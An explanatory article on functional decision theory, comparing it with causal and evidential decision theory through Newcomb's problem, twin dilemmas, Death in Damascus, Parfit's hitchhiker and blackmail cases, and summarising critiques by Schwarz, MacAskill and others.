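# Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's decision function

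## Newcomb's problem and the theories that came before

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision function would have the best results, rather than which act would have the best effects. Her decision function is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to an action that her reasoning computes. The two questions usually have the same answer, but their answers can differ when something else also computes or predicts that function, such as a forecaster who has studied her or a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, named the theory and set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

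Functional decision theory is meant as a rival to two older theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. In both, the agent maximizes expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, but the theories use different probabilities. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act). CDT uses P(outcome | do(act)), where "do", an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act by hand, recalculating whatever lies causally downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged.

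### Two answers to one problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that separates these theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the 2017 version, an agent faces a clear box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing, and has otherwise left it empty. The dollars stand for utility, so every $1,000 is worth the same.

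| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change the contents of box B. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), or $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has nearly always foreseen this choice and left box B empty, in which case she gets only $1,000.

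A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence of what is in box B. If she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (The 2017 paper's passage on EDT misprints the first figure as $999,000. Its passage on FDT, which also favours one-boxing, has the correct $990,000.) If the predictor's accuracy is *q*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *q*, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *q* is above 50.05%.

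EDT seems to make more money in Newcomb's problem, but it goes wrong when an act is evidence of a bad outcome without causing it. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Gum therefore protects both groups. But deciding to chew is evidence of having the gene, so an agent who acts on that evidence abstains. The better-known smoking lesion problem has the same structure.

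Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing further about her genes by giving in to it. But Yudkowsky notes that proponents of this "tickle defense" believe it also leads to two-boxing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued convincingly that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual.

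### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Two-boxers have long had to explain why one-boxers end up with the million. Their standard explanation, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could invent a reward for any way of choosing, however irrational. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who paid only those followers would make them rich without showing anything about how to choose.

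Their answer is that Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes based only on which choice she predicts, not on how the agent arrives at it. A causal theorist who predictably took one box would get the million too. They informally call a problem fair when it rewards agents for what they do or would do and not for the theory they follow, but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

The argument from precommitment is a stronger challenge to CDT because it relies only on CDT's own calculations. Suppose the agent hears about the game before the predictor has studied her, and someone offers to sell her a device that will make her take one box. Her disposition can still causally affect the prediction, so she expects $990,000 with the device and only $11,000 without it, since she knows she would otherwise two-box. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the device.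 Once the predictor has sealed the boxes, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to have it removed. She would never pay for a device that stops her chewing gum, because abstaining does not change her genes. Yudkowsky concludes that Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem differ in structure, whereas Allan Gibbard and William Harper had treated them as the same in an influential 1978 paper.

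Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had.

Two-boxers reject this step. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she knew what was coming. But on his view, a bound agent is an automaton who executes a plan without deciding anything, so a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could not rationally *decide* to. He also does not accept that people should bind themselves in advance in case they ever meet such a predictor. He imagines a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game, so people committed to one-boxing in the original problem collect $1,000, while those committed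 to two-boxing collect $1,001,000.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, the revenge game is unfair because the payout depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the games, since each demon favours a disposition, but the original predictor responds to the very choice the agent is about to make. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that should matter to a theory of rationality. How often life resembles either game is a separate question. A reader of Schwarz's post fairly pointed out that people extend trust to those they judge trustworthy all the time, while revengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, which leaves fewer everyday cases where a purely selfish calculation goes wrong.

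### Earlier proposals in philosophy

Philosophers had been working on this gap between the best disposition and the best act for decades. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, provided the joint result is better for her than if everyone defected. She does so even when cheating would benefit her more in the moment. Gauthier argued that other people can partly tell who has this disposition, and that they let those who have it into bargains from which they exclude cheats. Since the disposition benefits its owner, he held, the acts that flow from it are rational. FDT applies to every choice, not just bargains, and does not depend on anyone seeing the agent's disposition. An FDT agent takes into account even a twin in a sealed room who will never learn of her reputation.

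Edward McClennen called his proposal resolute choice: adopt the plan that looks best at the outset, then carry it out, even if a fresh calculation halfway through would favour something else. Yudkowsky takes an example from McClennen's work of 1985. Row moves first, choosing D or not-D, and Column answers with U or not-U. The payoffs, Row's first, are these:

| | Column: not-U | Column: U |
|---|---|---|
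| Row: not-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row: D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays D, since not-D would then give Row only 1, and each gets 2. If Row could rely on Column to answer not-D with not-U, Row would get 4 and Column 3. A resolute Column plans to answer that way and sticks to the plan. Unlike FDT, resoluteness requires the agent to have made a plan beforehand.

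Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", which Schwarz cites from an undated manuscript, does not require a plan. In Schwarz's summary of this family of theories, the agent chooses an act because agents who do well in that situation are disposed to choose it. The agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who does this", which could easily be true. FDT instead has the agent suppose that a fixed function gives an output that it may not actually give. Schwarz could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred this harder supposition. FDT's supposition also covers every other agent who computes the same function, whereas Fisher's covers only the agent herself.

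Christopher Meacham's "Binding and its Consequences" (2010) comes closest to FDT in its verdicts. Meacham considers a rule on which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act, judging by their initial beliefs. This rule turns the precommitment argument into a decision theory. It leaves open how to work out what a given commitment would bring about, and FDT tries to supply that method.

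Wolfgang Spohn defended one-boxing within CDT. In a 2012 paper subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", he argued that the agent's model of the world should include her own state of deliberation, with its beliefs and desires, as a cause of her act. That state also helps cause the prediction, so an agent who reasons about it can favour one-boxing on causal grounds. Because the argument relies on a causal connection, it does not cover two strangers who happen to reason identically without a significant common cause.

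### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, puts the computation itself into the agent's model of the world. He published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in August 2009 and a long paper the next year. The summary begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Even someone who knows the exact physical starting state of each calculator, on learning that the Mars display reads 56,088, will expect the same on Venus. Yet the usual rules for causal graphs imply that, given those starting states, any remaining uncertainty about one display is independent of the other. The remaining uncertainty is about a fact of arithmetic, so Yudkowsky gives that fact its own node in the graph, as a parent of both displays.

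A decision gets the same treatment. The agent's body and the predictor's model of her both hang from a node for the output of her computation, and she makes her hypothetical changes there instead of at her physical act. The rule in one sentence is "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", along with every other instance or simulation of it. In symbols, she picks the action *A* that maximizes

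Σ U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe),

summed over outcomes *O*, where □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so". The gene in the chewing-gum case does not hang from the node, so a follower of TDT chews gum and also takes one box. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no full account of how to draw such graphs, particularly where one computation reasons loosely about another without simulating it.

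Wei Dai saw little hope of TDT appearing soon, so he set out his own approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded that year. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. The physical universe is a larger program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. For each possible *Y*, the agent estimates how all the world-programs it cares about would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*, and it returns the *Y* with the highest expected utility. This became updateless decision theory (UDT), so named because the agent never explicitly updates the probabilities of those worlds based on *X*.

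Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, shows the effect of not conditioning on observations. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100 she has. On tails, the predictor pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent who conditions on that result can only lose by paying, so she keeps her money. Under UDT, she weighs both outcomes as they stood before the toss. If the predictor is reliable, paying leaves her with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves her with $100 either way, so she pays. Under TDT the agent refuses, and *New paper*, a 2017 MIRI announcement, describes conditioning on observations as that theory's mistake.

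Dai soon found a fault in his own rule. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of her that saw the other side would have chosen differently. Someone who settles each case separately may take the $10, if she expects her counterpart to. The repair is to choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, compute

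EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the ways the worlds might run and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. Find the best mapping before looking at any input, then do whatever it assigns to the input that arrives. In the coin example this always yields the $20.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote in a comment on the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT was "intended as an umbrella term for MIRI-style decision theories", and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* he called it an overarching framework, in contrast to a specific theory such as an updateless form of EDT. The theories under the term differ. Yudkowsky and Soares build their formula on causal-style graphs, while Dai, by Soares's account, prefers to condition on logical facts in the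 evidential manner. The formula in the 2017 paper also selects single actions, although a footnote states a preference for policies. A broad term makes it easier to explain what these theories share, but checking the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals requires a particular version of it.

### Publication

Yudkowsky and Soares's paper has circulated as a preprint since 2017. Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already gone through one round of review, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz granted that it made a significant point. He attributed the rejection mainly to its presentation, which was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", rather than to its authors being outsiders.

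Schwarz complained, among other things, that FDT closely resembles the theories of Fisher and Gauthier and that the manuscript mentions neither. The preprint cites a 1994 article by Gauthier, though not *Morals by Agreement*, in a one-sentence list of people who had explored similar ideas. The list also includes Spohn, Meacham and Dai, but not Fisher. This hardly meets the complaint, since Schwarz had asked for an account of how FDT relates to these earlier proposals.

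A companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fared better. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein prepared a first version for the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published the revised version (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). It presents new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and offers FDT as the theory that handles both sets. The workshop version's abstract ended with a warning that a full specification of FDT would need "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity", but the journal version's abstract omits this warning.

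## Subjunctive dependence: what changes along with the decision

Subjunctive dependence is the central relation in FDT. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, similar to those in Yudkowsky's summary of TDT. The calculators are on opposite sides of the globe, and each is adding 6288 and 1048. If the function's output were different, both displays would be different.

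Two calculators can be subjunctively dependent without a shared cause. If humans and a distant alien species discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidental match doesn't count, so if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one. For a follower of FDT, Newcomb's predictor is like a second calculator doing the same calculation, so its prediction would change with the decision. A gene that causes both a habit and a disease would stay the same whatever the agent decided, like the colour of the Tokyo calculator.

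### The rule

An agent who follows FDT takes the action that this formula selects:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* is her probability distribution over how the world might be, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what she has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome, E is its expectation, and "argmax" picks the action *a* that makes the expectation largest. On the left, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the action she takes. Inside the "do", the same expression names a variable in her model that represents the output of her decision function. She sets that variable to each available action in turn, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and compares the results. This is self-referential but not viciously circular, because she can include the variable without knowing its value.

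In the same notation, CDT's rule is:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

ACT is what the agent physically does, and OBS is what she observes. A follower of CDT sets ACT and leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. A follower of FDT sets a node further upstream, on which her act and any copy or prediction of it depend. A follower of CDT also conditions on her observation, OBS = *x*, whereas a follower of FDT uses *x* only to determine which variable to set. This second difference matters only when the agent can observe something that depends on her own choice. If her act causes everything it correlates with, CDT, FDT and EDT all agree.

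In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both depend on the decision function. Setting the function's output to "one-box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 1% likely. Each option therefore has the same expected value as under EDT, but a follower of FDT relies on the prediction's dependence on her function, not just its correlation with her act.

Such an agent can be almost certain that she will one-box, and so 99% sure that the box is full. She still doesn't take both boxes, because when she considers doing so, she supposes that her function outputs "two-box", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. She doesn't think any signal travels back in time. Two-boxers object that taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the box holds. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that this comparison holds the prediction fixed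 while the choice varies, which is how CDT constructs alternatives and is the point in dispute.

Schwarz thinks ordinary English supports the two-boxer. If the box is empty, you would get nothing by taking only that box. He grants that a highly reliable predictor can also allow a reading that favors one-boxing. He advises dropping claims about what would happen if the agent took one box, and talking only about what would be true if FDT's output were "one-box". FDT's formula already works that way, so the theory loses little from this change.

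### An exact copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT sees that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. A follower of FDT supposes that their shared decision function outputs "cooperate", then that it outputs "defect". The twins act alike in both cases, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

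In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which you are a deterministic AI system. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, separate the two of you by light-years, and give you both exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard, and some markers. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. Whatever you write on your whiteboard, your copy writes on its own. Even if someone offers you ten million dollars to make the boards differ, you will fail, because your copy makes every attempt that you make.

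Carlsmith concludes that you control what your copy does, in the sense that matters for choosing, without causing it. A follower of CDT who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But she knows that she will get $1 million if she cooperates, so her $10,000 estimate for cooperating is wrong.

The same reasoning extends to the past. If the authorities made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday, your state on Monday and the program you run already determined Friday's choice. When you cooperate on Friday, you settle what that Monday state was always going to produce. Carlsmith doesn't call this changing the past, but he points out that nobody in a deterministic world changes the future in that sense either. He relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events determine it.

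The case is a strong reason to reject CDT's answer, since it involves no predictor that rewards irrationality. But it doesn't favor FDT over EDT, whose followers also cooperate, and Carlsmith himself is unsure what should replace CDT. Schwarz calls the advice to cooperate insane, though he grants that people who follow it do better. He would rather build agents who care about each other. With Carlsmith's payoffs, an agent that valued its copy's money as much as its own would send the million for purely causal reasons. That may be a good way to design cooperative agents, but it changes what the agent wants, since Carlsmith's agent wants money only for itself.

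### Lesions and termites

FDT and EDT come apart over correlations that don't run through the agent's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer, while people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Because the lesion works by changing what she wants, Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible sets of preferences, and so two decision functions she might be running. She can't tell which is hers. Setting the smoker's function to "smoke" changes her behaviour only if she has the lesion, which has probability *p*:

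- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Here *q* is the chance that the other function, which controls her if she has no lesion, outputs "smoke". Everything cancels except *p* × $1,000, so she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The correlation would worry an agent only if she lived among people who decide differently from her, didn't know this, and didn't know her own desires either.

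They prefer XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

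Given the letter, a recipient who pays has no termites, and one who refuses has them. A follower of EDT therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. She would pay even with perfect self-knowledge, so the tickle defense doesn't help. A follower of CDT refuses because her choice doesn't affect whether there are termites. She imagines that if she had paid, the same letter would still have come to the same infested house, which would make an infallible predictor wrong. A follower of FDT refuses because paying would change only whether the letter came. She thinks that a payer with an infested house would have received no letter but would still have had termites.

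Levinstein and Soares give the value of paying as −$1,001,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites), and the value of refusing as −$1,000,000 × P(termites). They subtract $1,000 for paying even when the payer has termites, although under the letter's terms she would never receive it in that case. The correct difference is $1,000 × P(no termites), which still favours refusing. An evidential reasoner who fixed her answer before any letter came would also refuse, because at that stage her answer is no evidence about termites. The case therefore counts against EDT combined with updating on the letter, and less clearly against evidential reasoning itself.

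### Death in Damascus

Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and has already predicted where the man will be. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the man values his life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If he is 90% confident that he will stay, then under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once he leans towards fleeing, he has reason to think Death will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. On James Joyce's account, he deliberates until the two options are equally good, which happens when his credence in staying is 50.05%. He then stays or flees, and dies either way. A follower of FDT reasons that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1.

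Arif Ahmed added a coin to the problem in 2014. In his version, fleeing is free, and for $1 the man can buy a truly random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Without it he is sure to die, and with it he has a 50% chance of survival. Under CDT, though, going to at least one of the two cities is worth $500 or more, while buying the coin is worth $499, so he declines it. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* explains that someone who is completely undecided is 50% confident that he would survive if he stayed, and equally confident that he would survive if he left.

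Schwarz does not accept that CDT errs here. He writes that most causal theorists would deny it, and that he knows of no case in which CDT "properly spelled out" gives a problematic verdict. Levinstein and Soares concede that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they offer another case in which the man can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If he dies there, he gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to him.

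| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules it out. Yet Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets 500 on Olympus and 0 elsewhere. A causal theorist who insists on comparing the options column by column has to recommend one that she knows will leave him with less, which is harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem. Followers of EDT buy the coin and climb the mountain too.

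### Where the graph comes from

All these verdicts depend on hand-drawn graphs. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button to kill all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT allows several models of the case. They treat psychopathy as a matter of how one would act, which makes it depend on her decision function, so she refrains. If psychopathy were instead a condition that bypassed her reasoning, she would use the prior probability that she had it, and might press.

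Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for deriving the graph. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but they know of no equivalent for logical structure, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". Deriving the graph is difficult because a fixed function necessarily gives the output it does. If it outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" is a counterpossible, a supposition that could not be true, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

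Schwarz points to how mathematicians handle such suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on this model, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is likely a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to work out only how predictions of her would change. This reply is fair for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but weaker for one who already knows that she one-boxes, because she has to suppose something she knows to be false.

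Schwarz also argues that the revised probabilities are incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, and no coherent probability function allows both. This incoherence would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT inherits Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected-utility maximization from constraints on preference and belief. They argue that the theorem leaves open how an agent should suppose her acts. Schwarz replies that it requires coherent probabilities, and also that the agent perform an act under the supposition used to evaluate it. The second requirement fails in blackmail cases because, if FDT's output is "refuse", the blackmailer probably never writes and the agent never gets to refuse. FDT could do without the theorem, but it would then lack the formal backing that Yudkowsky and Soares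 claim for it.

He also asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem holds fixed her function's outputs for other problems. If she does not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

### Crude predictors and foreign calculators

Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that most predictors compute anything like the agent's function. In his example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only that you are Scottish. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Demski suggested accepting that result, and Levinstein and Soares give the same verdict about a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor works.

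That answer needs qualifying when the agent knows the predictor's method. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor considered nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and a follower of EDT would also take both boxes. The objection is stronger when she knows only the predictor's track record, because she needs some way to judge how much of it reflects her own reasoning.

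MacAskill next imagines a physical process that causes both a tendency to one-box and money in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then makes the process gradually more like an agent making predictions, and at some point a tiny physical change flips the recommendation. A sharp flip is not necessarily a problem in itself, because with Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value as soon as it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, and near that threshold the two options are worth almost the same. But this defence works only if dependence comes in degrees, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms.

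MacAskill's deepest objection is that whether a predictor ran your algorithm is a matter of interpretation. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad, and MacAskill thinks no further fact settles the matter. This example may not be a problem for the theory, since anyone who knows the pattern can read one display off the other. It is harder to dismiss his other example, which relies on the fact that, on many accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might then happen to match the agent's function, and she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

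Demski replies that other theories share the difficulty. EDT, for example, has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. He adds that UDT has a clear standard of success in single-player games without using logical counterfactuals. Pointing out that other theories share the problem does not solve it, and CDT largely avoids it because it needs no account of when two processes run the same algorithm.

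### Looking for logical causes

A post titled *Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply the missing method. In ordinary statistics, two effects of one cause are correlated, but the correlation disappears once the cause is known. This pattern, called conditional independence, narrows down which causal graphs fit the data. The post proposes treating logical facts the same way, by guessing a graph, checking whether the agent's probabilities for those facts show the independence that the graph implies, and revising the graph until they do.

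The check works only while the agent is uncertain. Once she knows the facts, their probabilities are near 0 or 1 and no pattern remains. She would have to go back to the probabilities she assigned before she knew them, perhaps using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and refines them over time. Alternatively, two facts could be called dependent when their shortest proofs share structure. A commenter objected that this could capture only positive dependence, since having a proof of one claim never makes another harder to prove.

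Rewinding would partly answer Schwarz's worry that anything follows from a falsehood, because an agent who hasn't yet found the contradiction can still give the supposition a sensible probability. Her probabilities would not be fully coherent, but that is true of anyone who is unsure about a theorem. Considerable gaps remain. *Operationalizing FDT* starts from an intuitive guess at the graph and proposes no specific way to forget a logical fact. Different graphs can also fit the same pattern of independence, though the paper predicts that real graphs will be rich enough to tell apart.

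The author is also undecided about whether the agent should cut the arrows leading into her decision node, as Pearl's operator does. Suppose that early in life she found a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would not affect whether she dies soon. She keeps the $10 if she cuts the arrows. Leaving them in place makes her rule a variant of EDT, and she burns the money.

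## Acting against what one can see: transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and blackmail

A follower of FDT uses an observation only to settle which output of her decision function she is choosing, for example the output for "I see a full box" rather than the one for "I see an empty box". She then compares how things would go overall under each value of that output. Unlike a follower of CDT or EDT, she keeps possibilities in this comparison even if they conflict with what she sees.

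### Two full boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are clear. The predictor, again 99% accurate, has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees two full boxes takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so agents who follow these theories nearly always find box B empty.

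A follower of FDT has one output for when she sees a full box and another for when she sees an empty one. The prediction depends on the "full" output and determines whether the box is full. If the "full" output is "one-box", she finds a full box 99% of the time and takes $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time the predictor has erred, so she finds an empty box and takes both boxes for $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,010. If the "full" output is "two-box", she finds an empty box 99% of the time and gets $1,000, and finds a full one 1% of the time and gets $1,001,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. She therefore takes only the full box, even though she can see that taking both would give her another $1,000.

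These sums work only if she doesn't condition on the box being full. The expression Yudkowsky and Soares give for this problem includes that condition, which would exclude every case with an empty box and make two-boxing better by $1,000. Their calculation leaves it out, as their general formula requires.

They would rather have the agent choose a whole policy than a single output, and here there are four policies:

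| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

Choosing the best policy gives her the same output as choosing that output alone. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the two methods differ only in problems with several agents. One example is the earlier choice between $10 and $20, where an agent had to match her own simulation.

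### The hitchhiker and the coin

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an older problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

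Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under CDT and EDT she keeps the money. She can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without her. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in box A. If the driver misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of non-payers, payers lose $10,990 on average and non-payers lose $990,000. The difference of $979,010 is the same as between one-boxing and two-boxing on a full box.

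Even so, many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing. One story draws attention to the money and the other to the threat of death, and cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But the two cases might really differ. Someone who would give up $1,000 to keep her word has an ordinary causal reason to pay the driver, but she has no such obligation in the box problem.

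In both of these problems the agent at least gets the reward she is paying for. In counterfactual mugging she is asked for $100 after the coin has landed heads, and she knows she will get nothing back, because the $10,000 was on offer only for tails. She still pays under a policy-choosing version of FDT, as she does under UDT, because she learns from the heads result only which output she is setting, and tails keeps its probability of one half.

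The case gets harder if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. If the agent couldn't calculate the digit at the start, she gave each answer a probability of one half, and on those odds she should pay. If she knew the digit from the start, the branch with the $10,000 has probability zero and she should keep her money. FDT's formula uses her probabilities *P* without conditioning on what she observes, but it doesn't specify how much arithmetic *P* already includes. Unlike a coin toss, the digits of pi have no time before they were fixed, so someone has to decide how much the agent should know at the start.

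### Refusing a blackmailer

In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer holds information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a blackmail letter. Unlike in XOR blackmail, paying would prevent the harm, so followers of both CDT and EDT pay, which makes them good targets.

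A follower of FDT reasons that if her output on receiving such a letter is "pay", the letter comes and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the letter comes only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. If that happens at a rate *e*, refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, which is less than $1,000 as long as *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. Their conclusion holds at 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

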